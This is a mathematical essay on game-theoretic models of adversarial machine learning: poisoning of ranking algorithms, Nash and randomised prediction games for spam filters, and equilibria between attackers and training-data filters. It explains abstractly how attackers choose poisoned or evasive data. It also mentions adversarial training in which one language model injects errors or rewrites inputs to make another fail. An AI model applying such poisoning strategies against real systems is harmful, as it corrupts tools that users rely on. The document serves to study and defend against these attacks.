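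A contraction would have only one fixed point, so the attacker could hit only one target exactly. The attack is dangerous because the attacker can choose among many targets, and this ability is incompatible with the proposition.

The attack itself doesn't rely on repeatedly applying a contraction. Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker with complete information can make HodgeRank return the desired scores. Their proof uses the condition that the learner's optimal scores must satisfy, and the attacker looks for data for which the desired scores satisfy it.

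### The definition and what it should say

Ma and colleagues then define a continuous operator game as a combination of three things:

- a finite, non-empty set of players;
- a set S, which is the union of the players' strategy sets Sₚ, each of them a non-empty compact metric space;
- for each player p, a continuous operator Tₚ from Sₚ to n-dimensional space, which acts as the payoff.

Their Theorem 1 states that every continuous operator game has a mixed equilibrium. Taken literally, the definition has several problems.

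S should be the product of the players' strategy sets, not their union. A combination of choices contains one choice for each player, such as "the attacker makes Ann win 60 comparisons and the learner publishes 0.6", whereas an element of the union is a single choice by one player. In the example, the attacker's strategy set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.7 and the learner's is the interval from 0 to 1. Their union is the interval from 0 to 1, and a number in it such as 0.5 could be either player's choice.

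A more serious problem is that each payoff depends only on the player's own choice. The learner's payoff would then be the same whatever the attacker did to the data, so the game would not model an attack. If the payoffs were real numbers, an equilibrium would still exist, but trivially, because each player would separately maximise a continuous function on a compact set. The players would not need to randomise, and the proof would not need a fixed-point theorem.

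The payoffs are also lists of n numbers, and a player can't maximise a list without a rule for deciding whether, for example, (1, 0) is better or worse than (0, 1). Just before the definition, Ma and colleagues introduce a preference relation that could serve as this rule, but the definition does not use it.

Part of the trouble is that T_R, originally the map from data to scores, now also denotes the learner's payoff. In the example, if x is Ann's share of wins in the data and s is the published score, the map is s = x. A suitable payoff is −(s − x)², which measures how well any score s fits the data. The claim about fixed points concerns the map, but the existence theorem concerns the payoff.

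The proof avoids these problems. In the appendix, Ma and colleagues consider only real-valued payoffs and compare what each choice gives a player when the other players use their mixtures, so the payoffs there depend on everyone's choices. Their grid also divides the product of the strategy sets into cells. The definition that matches the proof has a finite set of players and, for each player p, a non-empty compact metric space Sₚ of strategies and a real-valued payoff uₚ that is continuous on the product of all the strategy sets.

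This is the usual definition of a continuous game, and it also appears in *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (2007). In one of that paper's examples, each player chooses an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, so the strategy sets can be infinite-dimensional. Every mixture of sequences in that game has the same payoffs as the sequence of its averages, so any mixed equilibrium can be turned into a pure one. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a machine-learning paper, likewise lets each payoff depend on every player's choice, and states the mixed existence theorem for compact sets in finite dimensions.

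With the corrected definition, Theorem 1 is Glicksberg's theorem. Ma and colleagues say that the result has this name when the payoffs are continuous utility functions. Operators with several outputs might have made their version more general, but the proof does not cover them. As stated, Glicksberg's theorem is broader because it allows compact Hausdorff spaces, including some without any notion of distance. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) describes this extra generality as illusory for games with continuous payoffs.

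The problems with the definition are in the 2022 preprint. Ma and colleagues may have corrected some of them in the version they published under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

### Making the strategy sets compact

When Ma and colleagues apply the theorem to HodgeRank, they let the learner choose any list of n real scores. The scores can grow without limit, so this set is not compact, although they call it compact.

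However, their version of HodgeRank includes a penalty on large scores, and this is enough to repair the argument. Let cᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons in which i beats j. The learner minimises

½ Σ cᵢⱼ (1 − (θᵢ − θⱼ))² + λ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared scores and λ > 0 is the weight of the penalty. If all the scores are zero, every bracket equals 1 and the penalty vanishes, so the total is C/2, where C is the number of comparisons. Any scores with λ‖θ‖² > C/2 are worse than that, because the penalty alone exceeds C/2. The learner's best response therefore always satisfies

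‖θ‖ ≤ √(C/(2λ)).

We can replace the learner's strategy set with the ball of this radius, which is compact and convex. If we divide the counts by their total, so that C = 1, and set λ = 0.01, the radius is about 7.1. The restriction does not create false equilibria, because the learner's best response lies in the ball even without it. This is also true if the attacker randomises, since the learner's average loss has the same form, with average counts in place of cᵢⱼ.

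The argument would fail without the penalty, because adding the same number to all the scores does not change the fit, so the set of best responses would be unbounded. Ma and colleagues also attack RankCentrality, a ranking method that needs no penalty because its scores are probabilities that add up to 1. The learner's strategy set can therefore be the set of all such lists of scores, which is compact.

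The repair for HodgeRank assumes a limit on C, and therefore on the attacker. To expose the full vulnerability of the algorithms, Ma and colleagues set no limit on how many comparisons the attacker can add, delete or reverse, so the attacker's strategy set is not compact either. Capping the total number of comparisons would make it compact, as would letting the attacker choose only the proportions of the different comparisons, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Ma and colleagues use such proportions when they compute the attack.

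Another way to deal with unbounded sets is to allow more general kinds of randomising. *All Games Have Equilibria* considers finitely additive probabilities, for which the probabilities of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the probability that one of them happens. The attacker in the earlier example, who always gains by adding one more point, could then randomise over the number of points so that each particular number has probability 0 and the total is certain to exceed any given bound. The expected share of poisoned data would be 100%, the maximum possible, but nobody could carry out such an attack. The paper shows that if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs continuous, any equilibrium of this kind can be replaced by one in ordinary mixtures.

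Glicksberg's theorem requires continuous payoffs as well as compact strategy sets. It does not apply if the attacker's payoff is 1 when the desired candidate comes first and 0 otherwise, because that payoff is discontinuous at a tie. The candidate's lead over the strongest rival, minus a penalty for changing the data, would be a continuous alternative.

### A fixed point need not be an equilibrium

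Ma and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that the attacker's desired scores "could be a Nash equilibrium" and that the attack therefore has a chance of success. They conflate three claims: that the game has a mixed equilibrium, that a given target is a fixed point of the composition, and that this target is an equilibrium.

The example with Ann and Bob shows how they differ. The attacker chooses x, Ann's share of wins in the data, from 0.1 to 0.7, and the learner chooses a score s between 0 and 1. The learner's payoff is −(s − x)². The attacker wants a high score for Ann but is penalized for tampering, so its payoff is s − (x − 0.4)².

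The strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, so a mixed equilibrium exists. Every target from 0.5 to 0.7 is a fixed point of the composition, because the attacker can find data that produce it, but none of these targets is an equilibrium. If the attacker chooses x = 0.6 and the learner responds with s = 0.6, the attacker's payoff is 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56. With s held at 0.6, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires, the attacker would do better to restore the original data, which avoids the cost and raises the payoff to 0.6. The same reasoning applies to every other target. The only equilibrium is x = s = 0.4, in which there is no attack and Bob wins.

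Suppose instead, as Ma and colleagues do, that the attacker faces no penalty for changing the data and doesn't need to hide the changes. The attacker's payoff is now s, so the attacker can't affect it while s is held fixed. Every pair with s = x is then an equilibrium, including all the targets but also the original data and even x = s = 0.1, where the attacker has made Ann's position worse. Being an equilibrium is therefore no longer evidence that an attack will succeed.

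We can also make a target an equilibrium by restricting the attacker. If the attacker may only choose data that lead to a score of 0.6, then x = s = 0.6 is an equilibrium, because the attacker has no other option. The attack on HodgeRank works this way, as the attacker minimises the change to the data subject to the learner returning the target. If suitable data exist, this constraint guarantees success without the existence theorem.

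It seems more natural to let the attacker move first, since a ranking algorithm runs on data it has already received. An attacker who expects the learner to respond with s = x gets x − (x − 0.4)². Attacking with x = 0.7 therefore gives 0.61, which is more than the 0.4 from leaving the data alone. With this order of moves, the equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium.

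In *Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) study a different game, in which the attacker manipulates comparisons as they arrive, with incomplete knowledge, while the ranker controls the original source of the data. They consider existing attacks impractical because these assume an ideal opportunity and an excessively capable attacker. They model the interaction as a distributionally robust game, in which players allow for uncertainty about the distribution of the data. To show that its equilibrium can favour the attacker, they analyse the weaknesses of Bernoulli sampling, which keeps each incoming item with a fixed probability, and reservoir sampling, which maintains a random sample of fixed size.

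## Convex learners and equilibria without randomisation

Many standard learners, including logistic regression and support vector machines, minimise a convex loss over a convex set of parameters. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two parameter vectors is at most the average of its values at the two vectors. Such a learner gains nothing by randomising, because the average of its random parameters does at least as well. Games with convex learners can therefore have equilibria in which the learner, and sometimes the attacker too, does not randomise.

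### A hypothesis that need not change

Suppose the learner picks a hypothesis w from a set W, and an adversary responds by drawing examples from a distribution f(w) that favours examples on which w does badly. Let h(w) be the set of hypotheses with the lowest average loss on f(w). A learner who retrains on the adversary's examples moves from w to some member of h(w). A fixed point is a hypothesis w that belongs to h(w). No other hypothesis has a lower average loss on the examples the adversary draws in response to w, so the learner has no reason to change it.

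By Kakutani's theorem, a fixed point exists under three conditions:

- W is a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space.
- The loss on each example is convex in the hypothesis. The average loss is then convex too, so the hypotheses that minimise it form a convex set.
- The average loss of a hypothesis w′ on f(w) changes continuously with both w and w′. A minimum then exists, and h has a closed graph by Berge's theorem.

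The third condition requires the adversary's reaction to be continuous, but it need not be optimal. An adversary who always sends the most damaging example will often break this condition, as the attacker in the filter game does. We can avoid this problem by treating the adversary as a second player who can choose any distribution over a compact set of examples. If both payoffs are continuous, Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium in which the adversary may randomise but the learner does not. For example, in the game with damage |x − y|, the attacker mixes 0 and 1, while the defender always picks 1/2.

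A fixed point need not minimise the learner's loss. In the game with product ratings, the equilibrium score was about 0.256, and the attacker's ratings were 0.5 above it. Leaving aside the spread of the genuine ratings, the average squared error is 0.9 × 0.056² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.028. If the learner published 0.2, the true average, the attacker would respond with ratings of 0.7 and the error would be 0.025. But 0.2 is not a fixed point, because the learner's best response to ratings of 0.7 is 0.25.

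In general, finding a fixed point could take a lot of computation and data. In some applications, the learner may only need to do nearly as well over time as the best single hypothesis would have.

### Static prediction games

Brückner and colleagues apply this reasoning to spam, with a specific cost function for each player. Message i in the training sample has a list of features xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The learner chooses a list of weights w and classifies a message as spam if the weighted sum w·x is positive. The attacker, who represents all senders, replaces each xᵢ with xᵢ′ but cannot change its label.

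The altered sample stands in for future mail, and both players minimise costs computed on it:

- learner: Σ aᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρR(w)
- attacker: Σ bᵢ m(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + κT(x, x′)

The loss functions ℓ and m measure how unwelcome the classification of a message is to each player. The positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ, which add up to 1 for each player, set how much each message matters. The regulariser R penalises large weights, the regulariser T penalises large changes to the messages, and the positive numbers ρ and κ set the strength of these penalties.

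Brückner and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists under three assumptions. The losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in w·x′. The regularisers are twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each player's choices form a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space. The score w·x′ is linear in w for fixed x′ and in x′ for fixed w, so each player's objective is convex in that player's own choice.

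Strong convexity is more than the existence proof needs. It gives each player exactly one best response, so Brouwer's theorem would be enough here.

The assumption that the sets of choices are convex fits email imperfectly, because a word is either in a message or not. To make the attacker's set convex, the model has to allow fractions of a word. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make the learner more defensive than necessary, though less so than if it prepared for the worst case.

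### When the equilibrium is unique

To show that there is only one equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues use a condition due to Rosen. Put the slopes of the two costs into one list g, where each player's cost is differentiated with respect to that player's own choice. (Rosen also allows a positive weight for each player.) The condition is that

(g(u) − g(v)) · (u − v) > 0

for any two different combinations of choices u and v.

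To prove uniqueness, suppose u and v are distinct equilibria. At u, no player can lower their cost by moving towards v, so g(u) · (v − u) ≥ 0. Likewise, g(v) · (u − v) ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities gives (g(u) − g(v)) · (u − v) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition.

A game with one message and one feature shows how the regularisers help. Let R = w²/2 and T = (x′ − x)²/2, and suppose the two losses have the same second derivative q. Rosen's condition holds if the following expression is positive for all numbers s and t that are not both zero:

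q(x′s + wt)² + ρs² + κt² + (ℓ′ + m′)st

Here, s and t are small changes in w and x′, and ℓ′ and m′ are the slopes of the losses. The first term is never negative. The others have a positive sum if ρκ > ((ℓ′ + m′)/2)², so the equilibrium is unique if the product of the two penalties is large enough. If the second derivatives differed, the first term would no longer be a multiple of a square and could be negative.

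The general theorem has the same structure. It requires the two losses to have equal second derivatives and ρκ to exceed a bound that depends on the weights aᵢ and bᵢ, the curvature of the regularisers and the largest possible value of |ℓ′ + m′|/2. It also requires either that aᵢ = bᵢ for every message or that the cost of changing one message does not depend on changes to the others. Brückner and colleagues call requiring equal second derivatives a crucial restriction.

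Their theorem replaces one that Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, in whose proof Kanzow found a flaw. The old proof wrote a matrix as a sum of two others, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has the eigenvalues 12 and −8.

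### Nash logistic regression

In Nash logistic regression, Brückner and colleagues use the logistic loss instead of an error count, which is discontinuous and not convex. For a score z = w·x′, the learner's loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is large when the classification is badly wrong. The attacker's loss is log(1 + e^z) whatever the label, because both honest and abusive senders want their mail to get through. The learner's regulariser is half the sum of the squared weights, and the attacker's is half the average squared change to a message.

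Both losses have the same second derivative, e^z/(1 + e^z)². For spam, ℓ′ + m′ lies between −1 and 1. For legitimate mail, the two losses are identical and ℓ′ + m′ lies between 0 and 2. In both cases, |ℓ′ + m′|/2 is below 1. The learner's regulariser has curvature 1 and the attacker's has curvature 1/n, where n is the number of messages. The equilibrium is therefore unique if ρκ ≥ n Σ aᵢbᵢ. If all messages count equally, aᵢ = bᵢ = 1/n and the condition becomes ρκ ≥ 1.

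The largest values of ℓ′ + m′ come from legitimate mail, where the players want the same thing. Shared interests can create several equilibria, because the players may have more than one way to cooperate. Suppose a neutral newsletter, with x = 0, can adopt either of two styles, represented by positive and negative values of x′, and the filter can learn to trust either. At an equilibrium, both slopes are zero:

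- σx′ + ρw = 0
- σw + κx′ = 0

where σ = 1/(1 + e^(−wx′)). One solution is w = x′ = 0. In any other, w and x′ have opposite signs, so σ is below 1/2, and combining the equations gives σ² = ρκ. Other equilibria therefore exist only if ρκ < 1/4.

With ρ = κ = 0.1, there are three equilibria (w, x′): (0, 0), (1.48, −1.48) and (−1.48, 1.48). If the players choose from different equilibria, for example w = 1.48 and x′ = 1.48, the filter gives the newsletter a 90% probability of being spam, compared with 10% in either of the last two equilibria. Each player's cost is always strongly convex in their own choice, so strong convexity alone does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

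Brückner and colleagues also define a Nash support vector machine. The usual support vector machine loss has a kink, so they use a smooth version, which is zero for clearly correct classifications and grows linearly for clearly wrong ones. The equilibrium is unique if ρκ > n Σ aᵢbᵢ, which is almost the same condition as before.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues tested them by running two algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. The algorithms always found the same equilibrium when the condition for Nash logistic regression held, and also when ρκ was up to four times smaller than the condition requires. With still weaker regularisation, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria.

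### Tests on email

Brückner and colleagues compared the two Nash classifiers with ordinary logistic regression, an ordinary support vector machine, and a support vector machine with their smooth loss. They also tested Invar-SVM, which is trained for the worst case when an attacker can delete up to 25 words from each spam message. They used four collections of emails, each in chronological order: 169,612 from an email service provider, 128,117 from mailing lists supplemented with spam, 108,178 from their own mail, and 75,496 from a public benchmark, TREC 2007.

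The 2,000 oldest emails in each collection were for training, the next 2,000 for choosing settings, and the rest for testing. Each classifier trained on only 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. The score was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked mail that is spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

In one experiment, a simulated attacker either left the data alone or altered them as the equilibrium prescribes. The averages over 100 repetitions for logistic regression were:

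| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered data | Nash, unaltered data | Ordinary, altered data | Nash, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash version does better against the attacker it is designed for, but worse if the attacker does nothing. On the email provider's data, preparing for an attack worsens the result by 0.033 if none comes and improves it by only 0.013 if one does.

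The attacker in this experiment was built to follow the model. A second experiment used real mail from later dates, divided into 20 successive periods per collection, which gives 80 comparisons between any two methods. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. For the Nash support vector machine against the ordinary one, the counts were 65 and 2. Compared with Invar-SVM, each Nash method was significantly better in 57 comparisons, while Nash logistic regression was significantly worse in 5 and the Nash support vector machine in 3.

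These comparisons are not independent, because the same trained classifiers appear in all 20 periods. The advantage was slight on TREC 2007, which covers only a few months, and it shrank with larger training sets. One of the two algorithms took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

The results suggest that the Nash classifiers stay effective longer as mail changes, but they don't show that spammers play an equilibrium, and Brückner and colleagues say they cannot be certain that spammers do. They also found it hard to estimate κ, the attacker's reluctance to change messages, because varying it made almost no difference on the data they used to choose settings.

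The predicted attack does look realistic in one respect. On the provider's data, Nash logistic regression predicts that spammers add 22.5 words to an average message and delete 31.2, while honest senders add 0.7 and delete 1.0, though the model allows honest senders to make larger changes.

### What carries over to poisoning

These games model evasion, but the existence proof depends only on the costs and the sets of choices, not on when the attacker changes the data. It would also cover an attacker who alters a fixed number of training points, as long as the costs are continuous and convex in each player's own choice. Flipping labels and choosing how many points to add are discrete choices and would need a different model.

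The interpretation is harder to transfer to poisoning. Someone who poisons a filter usually wants it to make mistakes on clean messages x, so the attacker's loss depends on w·x, not w·x′. With w held fixed, changing the data only adds the penalty T to that loss. As in the election between Ann and Bob, the attacker therefore leaves the data unchanged at equilibrium.

Letting the attacker move first avoids this, but the attacker's cost then depends on the data through the trained model, so it need not be convex even if the learner's loss is.

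When a filter retrains on the mail it receives, evasion and poisoning overlap, because a message that gets past the filter this week can become training data next week. Brückner and colleagues suggest modelling this as a simultaneous game that the players repeat. Their theorem then applies to each round separately, but not to an attacker who accepts a loss in one round to corrupt the filter for the next.

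### Randomised prediction games

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets both players randomise. The learner draws its weights from one probability distribution, and the attacker draws the altered data from another. Each player chooses the parameters of their own distribution, which in the main example are the means and standard deviations of normal distributions.

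This differs from the mixed strategies in Glicksberg's theorem, where a player may use any distribution. An even mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal, so restricting the players to this family removes the convexity that mixing automatically provides. Rota Bulò and colleagues therefore use the existence theorem for pure equilibria, treating the parameters as the players' choices. Each player's average cost must be quasi-convex in that player's own parameters, meaning its negative is quasi-concave.

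For a linear support vector machine, the theorem's conditions hold if the parameters are bounded. A normally distributed weight equals μ + sz, where z is a standard normal variable, so it is linear in the mean μ and the standard deviation s. The cost function is convex in the weight, so its average is convex in μ and s.

The same convexity means that random variation around a mean never lowers a player's average cost, so neither player gains by randomising. At an exact equilibrium, each player therefore uses the smallest standard deviation allowed. In their experiments, Rota Bulò and colleagues set the minimum variance at 10⁻⁶ for each of the learner's weights and 10⁻³ for each of the attacker's features.

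Rota Bulò and colleagues again use Rosen's condition for uniqueness. Their support vector machine does not satisfy the assumptions, because it adds a constant to every score and no regulariser penalises that constant. They could have added a penalty, but they chose not to insist on uniqueness, because stronger regularisation weakens one of the players. A heavily penalised attacker barely changes the data, so the learner has little to defend against and learns a looser boundary around legitimate examples.

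The experiments used linear classifiers on handwritten digits, TREC 2007 spam and malicious PDF files. The test attacker knew the classifier exactly and made the most damaging change within a given limit, rather than playing the equilibrium strategy. The measure was the share of attacks detected when 1% of legitimate examples caused false alarms.

On spam and PDF files, the randomised method and Invar-SVM withstood growing attacks better than the ordinary and Nash support vector machines, though on PDF files their detection was slightly lower without an attack. On digits, the randomised method did about as well as the Nash support vector machine at telling 1 from 3, and about as well as Invar-SVM at telling 6 from 7.

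Invar-SVM performed better than the Nash support vector machine in the later tests, although it had performed worse on the email that Brückner and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that the later tests used a worst-case attacker, which Invar-SVM is designed to handle.

For spam, Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the robustness to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more words. They leave open how it relates to randomisation. The minimum noise in the attacker's data may contribute, since it penalises a classifier that relies heavily on a few features. Unlike the attacker in Brückner and colleagues' work, theirs also tries to have legitimate examples misclassified.

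The method extends to some non-linear classifiers if the attacker chooses points in the space of transformed features. If the attacker chooses the original inputs instead, its cost function is not quasi-convex for many such classifiers, so the existence theorem does not apply. An attacker who works with transformed features still has to find a real file that corresponds to the chosen point. This is generally a non-convex problem and may have several solutions.

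### Neural networks

The output of a neural network is not linear in its weights, and its loss is generally not convex in them. Suppose the learner wants a network that computes max(0, ux) + max(0, vx) to return |x|. The weights (u, v) = (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both achieve this, but with their average, (0, 0), the network always returns 0. The best responses therefore do not form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the weights. Larger networks have the same problem, because exchanging two hidden units leaves the output unchanged but averaging the two versions usually does not.

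A pure equilibrium may still exist, but the theorems for convex games no longer guarantee it. Three approaches in recent papers recover some kind of equilibrium:

*DUEL* (2026), a paper on training models that reason about text and images, studies a zero-sum game between a challenger and a solver. It assumes compact sets of weights and a continuous payoff, so Glicksberg's theorem gives a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises over weights. The paper justifies compactness by citing weight decay and gradient clipping. Weight decay only penalises large weights, and gradient clipping only limits the size of each training step, so neither explicitly limits the weights themselves. Such a limit would be easy to impose.

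A player who follows this equilibrium may need to choose at random among several networks. If the game is zero-sum and the learner's loss is convex in its predictions, the learner can average the networks' predictions instead.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one language model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They define a strategy as a probability distribution over a model's possible outputs. The number of texts up to a maximum length is finite, so these distributions form a compact, convex set and an equilibrium exists. They note that there may be no single set of weights that produces the equilibrium distribution, and that training may not find it.

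They also conclude that their regularised game has a unique equilibrium because each player's payoff is strongly concave in that player's own strategy. This does not follow in general, as the newsletter example shows. The regularisation also has to be strong enough relative to the players' effect on each other.

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) uses output distributions in a zero-sum game where one model rewrites inputs to make another model fail. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the correct label. It is convex in that probability but grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the paper requires the probability to stay above a positive minimum, which keeps the payoff continuous.

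**Using very wide networks.** Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) warn in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that zero-sum games between neural networks may have no equilibrium in the weights. They study games with hidden convexity, in which the cost is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, though neither property holds for the weights. A sufficiently wide network can fit almost any outputs on a fixed training set, which makes the convex structure usable.

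Alternating gradient steps provably reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability if the two-layer networks are wide enough and start from suitable random weights. No player randomises at this equilibrium. The proof requires smooth networks, a strongly convex cost on each player's own outputs, and an interaction that is linear in each player's outputs.

The required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of input features. With 1,000 examples and 100 features, n³/d is ten million, before constants and logarithmic factors. According to Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, ordinary training, with no opponent, needs a width that grows only in proportion to n.

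## Poisoning against data filters, where only randomised equilibria exist

A defender who filters the training data either keeps or removes each point, so a tiny change in a point's position can change the result abruptly. The existence theorems used so far require continuous payoffs, so they do not cover this case. Ou and Samavi, whose randomised spam filter was an example at the start, study such a game. They point out that earlier work on filters assumed either an attacker who ignores the filter or a defender whose filter is fixed and known to the attacker, whereas in their game both players choose their strategies.

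### The game

The attacker adds N points to the training data and chooses how far each lies from the centre of the genuine data. At each distance, the attacker puts the points where they do the most damage. The defender chooses a radius θ and removes every point farther than θ from the centre.

A poisoned point at distance r from the centre survives the filter if r ≤ θ. It then does damage E(r), which grows with r, although points very close to the centre do none. The filter also removes genuine points, which causes a loss Γ(θ) that grows as θ shrinks. The attacker's payoff is the total damage from the surviving poisoned points plus Γ(θ), and the defender loses the same amount.

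The game is zero-sum only because the attacker also gains from the loss of genuine data. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack* (Ou, 2020), a master's thesis that extends the paper, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption suits a saboteur better than a contractor who wants to block one email.

The model also measures distances from the centre of the genuine data, which the defender cannot observe directly. Ou and Samavi argue that a robust estimate, such as one based on medians, will be close enough if the attacker controls a fairly small share of the data.

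A simplified version has a single poisoned point and distances between 0 and 1. The damage is r and the cost of filtering is 1 − θ, so the attacker's payoff is

- r + 1 − θ if r ≤ θ, and
- 1 − θ if r > θ.

At θ = 1 the defender doesn't filter at all, and at θ = 0 the filter removes practically everything.

### Why pure choices chase each other

Suppose the defender starts without a filter. The attacker puts the point at distance 1 and gets a payoff of 1. The defender responds by setting the radius just below 1, which removes the point with almost no loss to the defender. The attacker moves the point inward to the new boundary, the defender tightens the filter again, and so on.

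The defender loses more genuine data with each step. Once the point is closer than 1/2, removing it gives the defender a loss above 1/2, while tolerating it gives a loss below 1/2. The defender then does better to switch the filter off, the attacker moves the point back out to 1, and the cycle repeats.

Ou and Samavi derive a similar pattern for the full game. In the abstract they claim to prove that no pure equilibrium exists, but in Proposition 1 they claim only that one is "very unlikely to exist". Their proof does not rule out a pure equilibrium when the distance at which poisoned points start to do damage equals the radius below which further filtering is no longer worthwhile. In a thesis, Ou restates the proposition to say that a pure equilibrium exists only in this case.

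The stronger claim in the abstract is correct if Γ is continuous and strictly decreasing, E is strictly increasing wherever it is positive, and poisoned points can do damage when there is no filter. There are two cases to rule out:

- **Some harmful points survive.** The attacker must then have put all the points exactly on the boundary, since any other position does less damage. But the defender could remove them all by tightening the filter very slightly.
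- **No harmful points survive.** If there is no filter, the attacker could do damage by moving a point outwards. If there is a filter, the defender could loosen it slightly without readmitting any of the removed points, and so recover some genuine data for free.

The second case covers the paper's exception, where the filter sits at the first harmful distance and the poisoned points lie just outside it. The defender could still gain by moving the filter slightly closer to the points, but if they are already very close, the gain is tiny, so this is an approximate equilibrium.

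An exact pure equilibrium is possible if Γ is flat somewhere. With a finite data set, Γ is constant between neighbouring genuine points, so the defender gains nothing by loosening the filter across that gap. The clearest example is a filter that can remove all harmful points without losing useful data, because the defender has no reason to loosen it and the attacker can't do any damage.

### What replaces continuity

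In the simplified game, if the defender chooses a radius of 0.6, the attacker's payoff is 1 for a point at 0.6 but only 0.4 for a point at 0.601. Because of this jump, Glicksberg's theorem does not apply. The defender also has no exact best response to a point at 0.8. Radii below 0.8 get better as they approach 0.8, but at a radius of exactly 0.8 the point survives.

Economists face the same difficulty with price competition, in which a firm that slightly undercuts its rival suddenly wins all the customers. An early general answer came from Dasgupta and Maskin (1982), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1986. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, a review of the field, describes their theorem. It gives a mixed equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact, convex sets in finite-dimensional space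 and the bounded payoffs meet three conditions, which are roughly as follows:

- A player loses almost nothing by replacing a choice with a random one very close to it.
- The payoffs jump only along finitely many lines or surfaces, such as the line on which two firms charge the same price.
- The sum of the players' payoffs does not suddenly drop at a limit.

The simplified filter game meets all three conditions. The attacker can randomise over distances slightly below r, and the defender over radii slightly below θ. The only jump is at r = θ, and the payoffs always add up to zero.

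Ou and Samavi use a more general theorem, which Reny (1999) proved in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* and which rests on two properties of a game. A game is payoff secure if, at every combination of choices, each player has some choice that gives almost the same payoff or more, even if the others then deviate slightly. It is reciprocally upper semicontinuous if, whenever one player's payoff suddenly drops at a limit, another player's payoff suddenly rises.

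A game with both properties has a pure equilibrium if its strategy sets are compact and convex and its payoffs are bounded and quasi-concave in each player's own choice. To obtain a mixed equilibrium, we can treat each mixture as a single choice. As in Glicksberg's theorem, randomising makes the strategy sets convex and the payoffs quasi-concave, so we only need to check the two properties for mixtures.

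### A gap in the short proof

Ou and Samavi's existence proof takes only a few lines. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity holds because the game is zero-sum, so when one player's payoff drops, the other's rises. For payoff security, they argue that each player can reduce the chosen radius slightly and lose only a little payoff. The attacker's point then still passes if the filter tightens slightly, and the defender's filter still removes points that move slightly inwards.

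This argument compares single radii, but the theorem requires payoff security for mixtures, which does not follow from payoff security in pure strategies. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, illustrates this with a zero-sum game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957. Two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. The first player loses 1 if y is strictly between x and x + 1/2, gets 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise. This game is payoff secure in pure strategies, but it has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

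Suppose the first player chooses x = 0.3. If the opponent's y is also 0.3, the first player wins by moving up slightly, but if y is 0.8, the same move turns a draw into a loss. Moving down has the opposite effects. The first player can therefore improve against either value of y with a small move, but if the opponent mixes 0.3 and 0.8, no small move helps in both cases.

In the filter game, a player can use the same adjustment against every choice by the opponent. Suppose the attacker moves the point inwards by 0.005. For any filter radius, a point that would have survived before the move still survives if the defender then tightens the filter by up to 0.005. The attacker loses at most 0.005 in damage from the move, and at most another 0.005 if the defender slightly loosens the filter and recovers genuine data. The defender doesn't need to adjust, because if the attacker's point moves slightly,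 it either does about as much damage as before or crosses the filter boundary outwards, which helps the defender.

Monteiro and Page call this property uniform payoff security. According to Reny's review, they proved that it carries over to mixed strategies. Since the payoffs add up to zero, a mixed equilibrium exists, and Ou and Samavi's Proposition 2 is correct for the simplified game.

For the full game, Γ must also be continuous, which Ou and Samavi assume as an approximation. The damage E must be continuous too, or moving a point slightly inwards could greatly reduce the attacker's payoff. They let the damage at a given distance depend on the number of points there. If this dependence isn't proportional, the payoff can jump when two groups of points merge. Their algorithm avoids this problem by multiplying the damage of one point by N.

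### The simplified game solved

We can find an equilibrium of the simplified game directly. Let the attacker choose r from a distribution with density f. If the defender loosens the filter from θ by a small amount h, this saves h in genuine data but lets in points that do about θ × f(θ) × h of damage on average. The two balance if f(θ) = 1/θ. The area under 1/r between 1/e (about 0.368) and 1 is 1, so the attacker uses the density 1/r on that interval.

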